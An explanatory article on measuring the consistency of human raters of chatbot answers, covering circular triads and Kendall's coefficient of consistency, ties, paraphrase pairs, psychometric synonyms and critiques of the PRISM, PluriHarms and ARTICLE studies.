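Counting cycles requires one rater to compare every item with every other. Seven chatbot answers to the same question make 21 pairs and 35 triples. The rater should see the pairs in random order and judge them all by the same criterion.

The number of comparisons each item wins is enough to count the cycles. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item that wins s comparisons beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all the items is the number of triples without a cycle. If the answers fit a perfect ranking, the seven items win 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The sum is then 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 35, which is the total number of triples, so there are no cycles. If every item wins three times, the sum is 21 and the other 14 triples are cycles, the most that any set of answers can contain.

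For n items the maximum, d_max, is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith divided the observed number of cycles, d, by this maximum to get a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − d / d_max.

It equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

One of their examples was a dog choosing between six foods, and the software page *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* reproduces the dog's choices. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. Five of the 20 triples were cycles, out of a possible eight, so the dog scored 0.375. Apple's single win was over meat, and four of the five cycles include that choice. If the dog had chosen meat instead, there would have been one cycle and a score of 0.875. One odd choice can therefore create several cycles, so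 a developer shouldn't count each cycle as a separate mistake.

The side of the screen on which each answer appears also matters. If the developer numbers the answers and always puts the lower number on the left, a rater who always clicks left produces a perfect ranking and a ζ of 1. If the developer assigns the sides at random, that rater looks like someone clicking at random. A better method is to arrange the seven answers in an imaginary circle and put each one on the left when it is compared with the next three. Every answer then appears three times on each side. A rater who always clicks the same side gives each answer three wins, which makes 14 cycles and a ζ of 0.

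### What careful and careless raters score

A random clicker has an average ζ of about 0.38, not 0. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. Random clicking therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of triples, or 8.75 of the 35 on average. The dog's five cycles were also exactly the number expected from random choice, although the software page describes them as "moderate consistency".

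Suppose a careful rater ranks three items in the order A, B, C and has the same flip rate ε on every pair. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C flips, which has probability ε(1 − ε)², or if only the other two comparisons flip, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). The total probability is ε(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1 and 35 triples, the rater makes 0.09 × 35 = 3.15 cycles on average, and ζ is about 0.78. The same rater would give different answers to 2ε(1 − ε) of repeated comparisons, which is twice the share of triples that form cycles.

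In practice, flips are more likely on close calls. Suppose the rater sees the seven answers as evenly spaced in quality and flips 25% of comparisons between neighbours, 10% between answers two places apart, and less than 4% between answers further apart. The average flip rate over all 21 pairs is still about 0.1, but the expected number of cycles falls to about 1.2 and ζ rises to 0.92. Cycles become rarer because each one requires either a flip on the easiest comparison in the triple or flips on both of the harder ones.

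| Rater comparing seven items | Expected cycles | Expected ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicker | 8.75 | 0.38 |
| Careful rater, flip rate 0.1 on every pair | 3.15 | 0.78 |
| Careful rater, average flip rate 0.1, mostly on close pairs | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Rater who always clicks one side, with the circular arrangement | 14 | 0 |

It is uncertain whether real mistakes follow this evenly spaced pattern. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can LLMs Rank?* that under this pattern the share of triples forming cycles shrinks quickly as the set grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. But when they asked three language models to compare homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share stayed roughly constant as the set grew, so the models' mistakes did not follow the pattern. A developer also cannot compare values of ζ from sets of different sizes,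 because the expected value for random clicking is about 0.38 with seven items, 0.30 with eight, and close to 0 with a very large set.

Any one person's count also varies by chance. The standard deviation is about 2.6 cycles for both the random clicker and the careful rater with a flip rate of 0.1 on every pair. The gap between their averages is 5.6 cycles, a little over two standard deviations. Repeating ten comparisons separates the same two raters about equally well and takes about the same effort, since ten comparisons shown twice require 20 judgments and a complete set requires 21.

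The usual significance test checks whether a rater made fewer cycles than someone choosing at random would. With seven items, a random clicker makes three or fewer cycles about 3% of the time and four or fewer about 7% of the time, so a rater must make three or fewer to pass at the 5% level. A careful rater who averages 3.15 cycles will often fail. Passing can support a claim that the rater was paying attention, but failing on one set is poor evidence that they weren't. Averaging over four sets halves the standard deviation but requires 84 comparisons.

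Cycle counts are also weak at detecting lasting cycles in noisy comparisons. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that Kendall and Babington Smith's test had limited power to detect when a set of comparisons didn't fit a ranking, because it examines triples separately. A method that pooled information from all the comparisons did much better.

### How dissenters score

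Reversing all of a rater's answers leaves the number of cycles unchanged. If the rater chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the reversed answers are B over A, C over B and A over C, which is the same cycle in the other direction. A dissenter who ranks the seven items in the opposite order to the majority therefore has the same expected ζ as a majority rater with the same flip rate. So does a dissenter with any other ranking, because the expected number of cycles, ε(1 − ε) × 35, doesn't depend on the ranking.

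This protection also covers views that a developer may not want. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that ζ cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias. It also misses a careless rater who follows a rule such as "pick the longer answer", because the rule produces no cycles.

A study of map design found two groups with different tastes and nearly equal consistency. In *From Top-Right to User-Right*, Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024) asked people where a town's name should go in relation to the dot that marks it. Each person judged all 28 pairs of eight positions on each of three maps, and the 84 comparisons took six minutes on average. The researchers sorted the 225 people who passed screening into three groups by their preferences. One group of 93 liked names directly above, below or beside the dot. Another group of 41 also liked names above and below, but preferred the upper right to the right.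 The average ζ was 0.83 in the larger group and 0.84 in the smaller one.

The other 91 people averaged only 0.44, when random clicking would give 0.30. They slightly favoured the upper right and hardly agreed with one another. Some may have been clicking carelessly, but plausibly many just don't mind where a map puts its labels. ζ can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had already removed 27% of participants, using ζ alongside response times, the balance of left and right choices, and participants' comments, so the remaining groups were more consistent than the original sample. Anyone copying the procedure should check its rule for cycles, which as published marks people as potentially inconsistent when they make *fewer* cycles than chance would produce. This is presumably a mistake.

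The choice of items can still put dissenters at a disadvantage. Suppose a developer picks seven answers that range from curt to warm because most raters care about warmth. The answers are evenly spaced for the majority, as in the earlier example, and a careful majority rater makes about 1.2 cycles. A dissenter who cares about accuracy might find the same answers only half as far apart. That rater would flip 37% of comparisons between neighbours and 25% between answers two places apart, making about four cycles and scoring 0.71 instead of 0.92, despite reading just as carefully. A developer can reduce this problem by using several sets whose answers differ in different ways.

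### Missing comparisons and ties

Most preference datasets were not designed for this check. A rater who sees only one pair per prompt never completes a triple. If a rater sees each pair with probability p, they complete any given triple with probability p³. With p = 0.4, a rater judges about eight of the 21 pairs but completes only 2.2 triples on average.

Pokharel and colleagues show how to estimate ζ from incomplete data. The developer multiplies the share of completed triples that form cycles by a known factor (2.5 for seven items) and subtracts the result from 1. In their simulation, the estimate was right on average even with only 20% of pairs. But they used 30 items, so 20% of the pairs still gave about 32 complete triples. An estimate based on two triples gives almost no information about a person.

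The first two comparisons in a triple can also rule out a cycle before the third is made. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of preferences between long answers, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) give the example of a rater who chooses B over both A and C. There can't be a cycle then, whichever of A and C wins the third comparison. The same is true if B loses both times. If a developer leaves out all such triples, random clickers will form cycles in half of the remaining triples, rather than in a quarter of all triples, so the cut-off has to change.

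Some ways of collecting data prevent cycles. A rater who ranks seven answers by dragging them into a list produces 21 implied comparisons with no cycles, even if the order is arbitrary. Software that skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones has the same effect. In both cases the interface guarantees a ζ of 1, however careless the rater is.

A "no preference" button helps with repeated comparisons but makes cycles harder to count. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that a triple can then take seven forms instead of two. The maximum number of inconsistent triples among four items rises from two to four, so the original formula for ζ no longer applies.

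Some of the triples that Kułakowski counts as inconsistent are sensible. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, but only the combined difference between A and C is large enough to notice. A careful rater will call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and choose A over C.

Hui and Berberich (2017) show the effect in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*. They took 12 web searches, with 12 documents for each, and paid crowd workers to say which of two documents was more relevant. When workers had to choose, 96% of triples of documents were free of contradictions, compared with only 75% when workers could declare a tie. With ties allowed, the figure was 98% for triples without ties, 90% for those with one tie, and 32% for those with two or more.

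Part of the difference comes from chance. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, calculates that random answers are free of contradictions in 75% of triples without ties, but in only 48% (13 of 27 cases) when a tie is a third option. Rescaling both results so that chance is 0 and perfect consistency is 1 gives 0.84 for forced choices and 0.52 with ties. The gap narrows but doesn't disappear. One remedy is to leave out triples with exactly two ties, so that careful raters aren't penalized for missing differences too small to notice. A rater who chose among the three options at random with equal probability would still contradict themselves in 38% of the remaining triples.

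Hui and Berberich's percentages describe the consistency of combined judgments, not of individual raters. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers combined their answers by weighted majority before looking for cycles, because no single worker had completed enough triples. Workers also had to match expert judgments on at least 70% of test questions, so the data may exclude some dissenters. For individual raters, Hui and Berberich cite earlier work by Carterette and colleagues, in which six trained judges were each consistent on at least 98% of triples.

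Cycles in combined answers can make disagreement look like noise. Suppose three careful raters rank the same items as ABC, BCA and CAB. None of them makes a cycle, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The cycle appears only in the majority vote, so removing any of the raters for it would be a mistake. Conversely, *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) notes that participants can agree closely and still have a low ζ if they all make the same inconsistent choices.

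### Cycles as a substitute for repeats

Amidei proposes measuring a rater's consistency with cycles instead of repeats. Repeats use paid time on questions the rater has already answered, and a second round adds errors from tiredness and distraction. Counting cycles needs no second round, so it also avoids the problem of raters remembering their earlier choices.

The proposal depends on the rater applying the same criterion throughout. A rater might prefer sentence A to B and B to C because of their grammar, then prefer C to A because it reads more smoothly. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. Amidei therefore considers the method less suitable for broad criteria such as "overall quality", which developers often ask raters to judge. It works better for narrow questions, such as which answer contains fewer factual errors.

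Looking for cycles can work even when raters can't declare a tie, though Amidei also considers it unsuitable in that case because random answers avoid cycles 75% of the time. Each triple therefore carries little information, but a complete set of comparisons among seven items contains 35 triples, enough to separate careful raters from random clickers about as well as ten repeats do. The paper contains no experiment, so this comparison rests on arithmetic.

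Another reason not to rely on cycles alone is that a rater can avoid them without ranking the items the same way each time. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a method that generates a new random ranking on every run would never produce a cycle, even though its rankings would be unrelated. They found a milder mismatch between ζ and stability in language models. LLaMA had the highest ζ on all four of their datasets, but on two of them its rankings changed more between runs than those of either other model. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four and the lowest ζ on three. People may behave differently, but a rater who settles on an arbitrary order and remembers it for an hour would pass a cycle check and then give inconsistent answers if the comparisons were repeated a week later.

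### Careful raters who make cycles

Cycles can also come from a rater's actual preferences. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who always chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities would produce a cycle. Seventeen students did, all in the direction this rule predicts.

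The same can happen with chatbot answers. Suppose answer A is the most accurate and the least brief, B is the briefest and the least clear, and C is the clearest and the least accurate. Each ranks second on its remaining quality. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Nurmi (2014), in *Are we done with preference rankings?*, argues that such preferences can rest on reasonable considerations.

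The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles in 1969 by making some differences easy to overlook. His gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. People tended to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but when choosing between the two extremes they noticed the difference and took the better odds. Tversky studied eight students, selected because they had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, and presented each choice to them 20 times.

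His conclusion that some people's preferences really were cyclic remained controversial. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) traces the dispute to his statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

Someone who changes their mind can also appear to have cyclic preferences. A rater might rank three answers ABC on a third of days, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. Over many repeats, they would prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle even though the rater's preferences were not cyclic on any day. A developer should therefore collect all three comparisons of a triple in one session.

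Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, and his collaborators use true-and-error models to separate lasting cycles from slips. In these models, each person has a true set of preferences, which may be cyclic, and each choice has its own error rate. They show every choice at least twice and estimate the error rates from how often people reverse their answers. They then check whether each person repeats the whole pattern of answers, instead of looking at each choice separately.

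A cycle that appears twice is much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than one that appears once. If the error rate is 0.1 for each of three choices, a person whose true preferences form a cycle will show it with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and will show it twice running 53% of the time. A person who truly ranks the items A, B, C will show the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.9² × 0.1, or 8%, and will repeat it only 0.7% of the time. A single cycle is therefore 9 times as likely to come from the person with cyclic preferences as from the other, and a repeated cycle is 81 times as likely.

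Birnbaum and his collaborators found few lasting cycles using this approach. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) found that few people repeated a cyclic pattern, and concluded that the data were compatible with nobody having cyclic preferences. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) reports that only one of 136 people gave answers that broke transitivity in two linked sets of gambles in the way that a rule like Tversky's predicts. That person's answers conflicted with the rule in another respect. Most people's preferences shifted during the study, which is why the researchers advise looking at whole patterns.

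There are exceptions. In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna designed gambles to provoke cycles through the two-out-of-three rule that May had described. *Dominance and transitivity* recounts that when Birnbaum reanalysed their data, 4 of the 11 triples showed small but statistically significant cycles. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) followed this up by showing people each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. All these studies used gambles with only a few numbers to weigh. Chatbot answers differ in more ways, and the criterion for judging them is often vaguer, so lasting cycles might be more common among their raters.

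No developer will repeat a comparison 60 times. *Individual true and error model* explores how to fit the model to one person's limited data and recommends Bayesian methods, including hierarchical ones. Hierarchical methods estimate each person's results partly from everyone else's. This helps when data are scarce, but the estimates no longer depend only on the rater's own answers, and the method can pull an unusual rater's estimates towards the group's.

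A simpler approach is to show a rater the three comparisons from one of their cycles again. With an error rate of 0.1, the rater will repeat the cycle 73% of the time if it reflects their preferences and about 8% of the time if it came from a single slip. A random clicker will repeat it 12.5% of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore a reason to keep the rater. If the cycle disappears, it could have come from a slip or from random clicking, and the developer needs more comparisons to tell which.

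### Whether to delete raters who seem irrational

Health economists have argued over a similar decision in discrete choice experiments, where people choose between options such as medical tests that differ in cost, waiting time and accuracy. Researchers often included a question in which one option was better in every respect, and deleted the answers of anyone who chose the other. In 2006 Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere argued that deleting these answers could remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and reduce statistical power. They noted that the usual models of choice already allow for some error, and did not claim that every answer was rational.

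In 2009, Mandy Ryan, Verity Watson and Vikki Entwistle asked people to think aloud as they chose. The standard checks classed some people as irrational even though their spoken reasons made sense. Some had chosen a more expensive medical test because they assumed that a higher price meant better quality. Others had decided everything on one feature, which looked like a shortcut, but their comments showed they cared about it far more than the rest. These checks did not involve cycles, but counting cycles carries the same risk because it leaves out the rater's reasons.

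Keeping every rater may also harm minorities. Suppose one rater in five clicks at random and only 5% of the careful raters prefer B. Then 14% of all answers favour B: 4 percentage points from careful raters and 10 from random clickers. A developer who keeps every answer will greatly overestimate support for B. If they study the people who chose B to find out what the minority wants, they will mostly be studying random clickers. As with flips, a statistical correction can fix the total, but it doesn't identify which votes for B came from careful raters.

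Lancsar and Louviere's objection is strongest when a developer removes a rater for a single contradiction. It is much weaker when a rater's answers to several complete sets contain as many cycles as chance would produce, especially if the answers also change when the same comparisons are repeated. Even then, asking the rater to explain a few choices takes little time and may reveal a reason that counting cycles did not.

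## Checking answers across reworded and related items

A rater who recognizes a repeated comparison can copy their earlier answer. Rewording the item makes that harder and shows whether the rater is responding to its meaning or its phrasing. But someone has to decide whether the two versions mean the same thing, which brings another person's judgment into a check that was supposed to rely on the rater's own answers. This problem is greater when the items are only related, rather than reworded versions of each other.

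### Writing paraphrase pairs and reversed items

A paraphrase pair is two items with the same meaning but different wording. When raters compare chatbot outputs, the developer can reword the question or the user's prompt, but not the outputs, because wording is part of what raters judge. Someone who chose an output for its plain style may reasonably change their mind if it is reworded.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, advise rewording items by changing the vocabulary, sentence structure or technical language without adding or removing information. They accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject pairing a question about whether a response is accurate with one about whether it is accurate and complete. Some of the pairs they accept are debatable. For example, they treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as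 equivalent, but a careful rater might find a racist joke harmful without thinking it dangerous.

Pairs that are not equivalent weaken the check. If a careful rater has a flip rate of 0.1 and rewording reverses their actual preference in one pair out of ten, their expected match rate falls from 82% to about 76%. The earlier ten-repeat test would then flag 21% of such raters instead of 9%. If the rewording changes the meaning only for people from one community, only careful raters from that community are wrongly flagged at the higher rate.

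A reversed item asks for the opposite judgment, such as which output is worse instead of which is better. A careful rater should then choose the other output, while a rater who always clicks left chooses the same output both times and contradicts themselves. This check works only if the developer keeps each output on the same side. If the developer also swaps the sides, the careful rater should click the same side again, so the rater who always clicks left appears consistent too.

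Careful raters can also get reversed items wrong. After 50 questions about which output is better, a rater may not notice the word "worse". Putting the reversed questions in a separate, clearly announced block reduces this risk. On rating scales, the developer also needs true opposites. "Helpful" and "harmful" are not opposites, because a polite refusal may be neither, and a rater can give it a low score on both scales without contradicting themselves.

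### Checking that the meaning is the same

Software can suggest paraphrase pairs but can't confirm them. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It found seven closely matched pairs in one dataset. A researcher read them and found that the two prompts made the same request in only three pairs.

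A better check is to have several people read both versions, explain what each one asks, and look for an answer that suits one but not the other. Some readers should come from outside the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a pair in which one prompt asks for steps to "hack" a computer and the other asks how to gain unauthorized access to one. To some programmers, hacking also means clever tinkering, so they might rate the first prompt as less harmful. A panel without programmers could easily miss this.

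Comparing the two versions' average ratings is useful but can hide the same problem. If 90% of raters see no difference and the other 10% rate one version 40 points higher, the averages differ by only four points. The developer should therefore calculate the difference separately for each group. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the questions and testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently even though they are otherwise alike on whatever it measures. The test only covers groups that the developer recorded, so a comment box beside each item is also useful.

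### Scoring the difference

For pairwise comparisons, the score is the share of paraphrase pairs on which the rater gives matching answers, as with exact repeats. For a 0–100 scale, it is the distance between the two ratings. If the second item is reversed, the developer first subtracts its rating from 100. A rater who always answers 50 then has a distance of 0, so reversed items don't detect raters who stay near the middle of the scale.

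A rater who picks points on the scale at random will give two ratings more than 15 points apart 72% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 49% of the time. These figures are a useful benchmark, but any fixed threshold favours people who use little of the scale. Someone who never goes below 60 or above 74 can't give two ratings 15 points apart, however carelessly they answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried a personal threshold based on the standard deviation of each rater's own differences between paired ratings. This removes the advantage of using a narrow range but makes the check more lenient for erratic raters, who have the largest standard deviations. An alternative is to divide a rater's average difference on paraphrase pairs by their average difference on pairs of unrelated items. The result is near 1 for a rater who clicks at random and well below 1 for a careful rater. If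 a rater gives every item the same score, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined, which is also a warning sign.

### The PRISM and PluriHarms study

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Neither dataset was designed for this check, so the researchers used embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contained no repeated prompts. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

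The PRISM figure counts both raters who changed their minds and raters who were scoring different responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response better. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. An appendix gives a much larger count at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55%. That count probably includes many pairs of different responses to the same prompt, which a careful rater would often score differently.

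Forty-four cases remained after the comparison was limited to the same prompt, response and chatbot. Their ratings were 15 to 90 points apart, with a mean difference of 35. One person, for example, rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

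The PluriHarms total has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and 392 of them come from the four pairs in which the researchers expected a difference. One of these pairs asked about students' records at a school, and the version asking for more personal details was meant to be rated more harmful. In 106 of the 392 observations, the rater scored the more harmful version more than 15 points higher. The appendix classes these ratings as consistent, yet they make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs in the headline figure. (The article's main text defines the categories differently, but its reported averages fit only the appendix's definitions.)

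The better evidence comes from the 281 observations on the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of them, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The results varied widely between pairs.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average rating of each version | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
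| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor pair may not be equivalent. Both prompts involve manipulating boron levels and defeating safety systems, but one aims to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the other to maximize power output. The first sounds like sabotage, while the second could come from a reckless engineer. Raters scored the second 14.9 points lower on average, which suggests that many noticed a difference, but this doesn't explain why one rater gave one prompt 100 and the other 0.

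In the app pair, one version says the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, and the other asks for "detailed steps". Elsewhere in the study, the researchers treat a statement of good intentions as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. By that standard, this pair isn't equivalent either. The two versions have almost identical average ratings, but more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart. Presumably some raters scored the first version higher and others the second, so the differences largely cancelled out.

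The same doubts apply to the four pairs with an expected direction. One pair asked which household items people use to injure themselves, and 11% of raters scored the version with a stated safety purpose more than 15 points higher than the version without one. The researchers suggest that ratings in the wrong direction reflect no real opinion. But a careful rater might suspect that people claim good intentions to get around a chatbot's safety rules. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should be rated as more harmful, and the paper acknowledges that independent checks would strengthen the results.

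### What caused the inconsistency

The researchers assigned a cause to each of the 44 PRISM cases by judging its content. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real opinion, because they could think of no reasonable preference about the response, as with a greeting. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, where a response could reasonably be judged in more than one way and the rater seemed to have used a different standard each time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

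They classified four cases as measurement artifacts, including a response that only repeated the user's words and received both 1 and 47. They attributed the last case to a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers classed all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They see this as support for their categories, but it follows largely from their method, since generic content was one of their main reasons for classing a case as a non-attitude. As with exact repeats, the ratings alone don't show whether a rater had no opinion or clicked without reading. This matters to a developer, who should remove the greeting if the rater had no opinion about it, but remove the rater if they weren't reading.

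Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention, because inconsistencies also occurred among raters who passed attention checks and answered clear items consistently, and because the inconsistencies depended on wording and content. This argument is only partly convincing, since the paper doesn't give a separate inconsistency rate for those raters, and people can pass an attention check and lose concentration later. Inattention could also depend on content, because a long technical prompt is easier to skim than a short question about a bank.

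The Goldman Sachs pair provides stronger evidence for their view. A random clicker would rate the two versions more than 30 points apart 49% of the time, but only 5% of raters did, so at most about a tenth of the raters clicked at random throughout. That tenth would account for about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor pair, so most of the large differences there would come from occasional lapses, unsettled opinions, or a real difference between the prompts.

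Pairs like this one are useful for screening. Almost everyone rated both questions near zero, so careful people had little reason to give different answers. A dissenter who thought both questions harmful could have rated each 80 and been just as consistent.

### Items that most people answer alike

Few existing datasets contain paraphrase pairs, so researchers often compare answers to related items instead. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, describe three measures of this kind, which psychologists use to find careless answers to questionnaires. (How accurately they do so comes up later, with the choice of cut-offs.)

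Psychometric synonyms are pairs of items that people in a sample tend to answer alike, usually with a correlation above 0.60. To score one person, the researcher correlates their answers to the first item of each pair with their answers to the second. A careful person should have a high positive correlation. Psychometric antonyms are pairs that people tend to answer in opposite ways, with a correlation below −0.60, so a careful person's correlation across these pairs should be negative.

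Personal reliability, also called even–odd consistency, requires a questionnaire with at least three scales, each made up of several items about one trait. The researcher splits each scale in half, usually into even- and odd-numbered items, scores the halves, and correlates a person's two sets of half-scores.

Goldammer and colleagues class all three as within-person measures, not norm-based ones. The final calculation is within-person, but other people's answers determined which items belong together. The measures therefore rely implicitly on a norm, because they test whether a person's views are organized in the same way as most people's.

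Suppose raters rate their agreement with four statements about chatbots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the sample, people who agree with statement 1 usually agree with statement 2, and likewise for statements 3 and 4, so the software makes two synonym pairs.

| Item | Typical rater | Careful dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots should explain how to take illegal drugs more safely | 5 | 5 |
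| 2. Chatbots should write jokes about religion | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Answers should begin with a greeting | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Answers should include emojis | 1 | 4 |

The typical rater gave 5 and 2 to the first items of the pairs, and 4 and 1 to the second items. Both lists fall, so the correlation is +1. The dissenter gave 5 and 2, then 1 and 4, which makes the correlation −1, the worst possible score. (With only two pairs, the result is always +1 or −1 unless one of the lists has no variation. Real questionnaires use more pairs and produce values in between.)

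Yet the dissenter's views make sense. She wants chatbots to give advice about drugs because it could save lives, and she dislikes jokes about religion because they hurt people. She finds greetings a waste of time but thinks emojis make lists easier to scan. If the developer had reworded the four statements, she would have rated them 5, 1, 2 and 4 again.

Some dissenters avoid this problem. Someone who answered 1, 2, 4 and 5 would disagree with the typical rater about everything but still have a correlation of +1, because this person's answers also rise and fall together within the pairs. Psychometric synonyms therefore count against people who combine opinions in an unusual way, but not against people who take the opposite side on the same issues as everyone else.

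The usual threshold for choosing pairs does little to protect raters who differ from the majority. Suppose two items correlate at 0.8 among 90% of raters and −0.8 among the other 10%, with the same average and spread in both groups. The whole-sample correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the items qualify as synonyms even though a tenth of the raters tend to answer them in opposite ways. Goldammer and colleagues say that pairs should ideally be chosen using careful raters' answers, but the researcher must then identify those raters before running the check.

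Personal reliability has a milder form of the same weakness. A friendliness scale might include both greetings and emojis because most people see both as part of friendliness. If those items fall in different halves, our dissenter's half-scores will differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues use a measure with a related flaw. They sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and compare the variance of a rater's scores within a theme with the variance across randomly chosen prompts. A high ratio counts as inconsistency. But a theme may contain both mild and severe prompts, and a rater who carefully distinguishes them will have a higher variance than one who gives them all 90. (The effect of removing people by this measure comes up later, with tests of whether filters remove dissenters.)

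A developer can avoid much of the hidden norm by choosing pairs by meaning before looking at any answers. When only related items are available, the developer should be able to explain why answering them differently would be contradictory, without appealing to the fact that most people answer them alike.

### Predicting a rater's labels with a language model

Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, look for inconsistency without having to choose pairs, by using Mistral-7B, a small language model. They assume that a consistent rater should be easy to predict. Their prompt contains ten randomly selected comments that a rater has labelled as offensive or not, along with the labels. The model then predicts how the same rater labelled each of the remaining comments, and they compare the predictions with the actual labels.

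The comparison uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If "offensive" is the label of interest, TP is the number of comments that both the rater and the model label offensive, FP is the number that only the model does, and FN is the number that only the rater does. A score of 1 means that the model and the rater labeled exactly the same comments offensive. The researchers treated raters who scored below a threshold as inconsistent and removed them. They tried several thresholds and focused on 0.45.

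The researchers tested the method on two datasets in which people from different political groups rated online comments on a five-point scale. They converted the lowest two points to "not offensive" and the other three to "offensive". They sampled 20,000 comments from the Toxicity Ratings dataset in sets of 20, each set labelled by the same five people. The VOICED dataset has 2,338 YouTube comments and 726 raters. With a threshold of 0.45, they kept about 70% of the raters in Toxicity Ratings and about 55% in VOICED. Democrats generally stayed in at higher rates than Republicans or independents.

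With sets of 20 comments, only ten remain for the test, so a single comment can decide whether a rater is kept. Suppose a rater considered three of the ten offensive. If the model finds two of them and raises one false alarm, F1 is 0.67 and the rater is kept, but if it finds only one, with the same false alarm, F1 falls to 0.40 and the rater is removed. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less reliable for people with few labels.

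The threshold also lets through many random clickers. Someone who picks points on the five-point scale at random will label a comment "offensive" 60% of the time. If the model calls five of the ten test comments offensive, this person has about a 70% chance of scoring above 0.45. But a careful rater who is hard to offend and objects only to the worst of those five comments would have an F1 of 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33 and would be removed. This calculation assumes that the model doesn't learn from the ten examples how tolerant the rater is, so the method's fairness depends largely on how much the model does learn.

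### Comparing ARTICLE with CrowdTruth

Dutta and colleagues compared their method, ARTICLE, with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by how well they agree with others. After removing raters by each method, they combined the remaining labels within each political group and had Mistral-7B predict the combined labels. Its F1 scores were slightly higher with ARTICLE than with CrowdTruth on Toxicity Ratings (0.67 to 0.70, against 0.64 to 0.67) and much higher on VOICED (0.56 to 0.62, against 0.44 to 0.45).

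This is weak evidence that ARTICLE removed careless people. The researchers used Mistral-7B to remove people whose labels the model predicted poorly, so it would naturally predict the remaining labels better. Removing careful people with unusual views could have the same effect.

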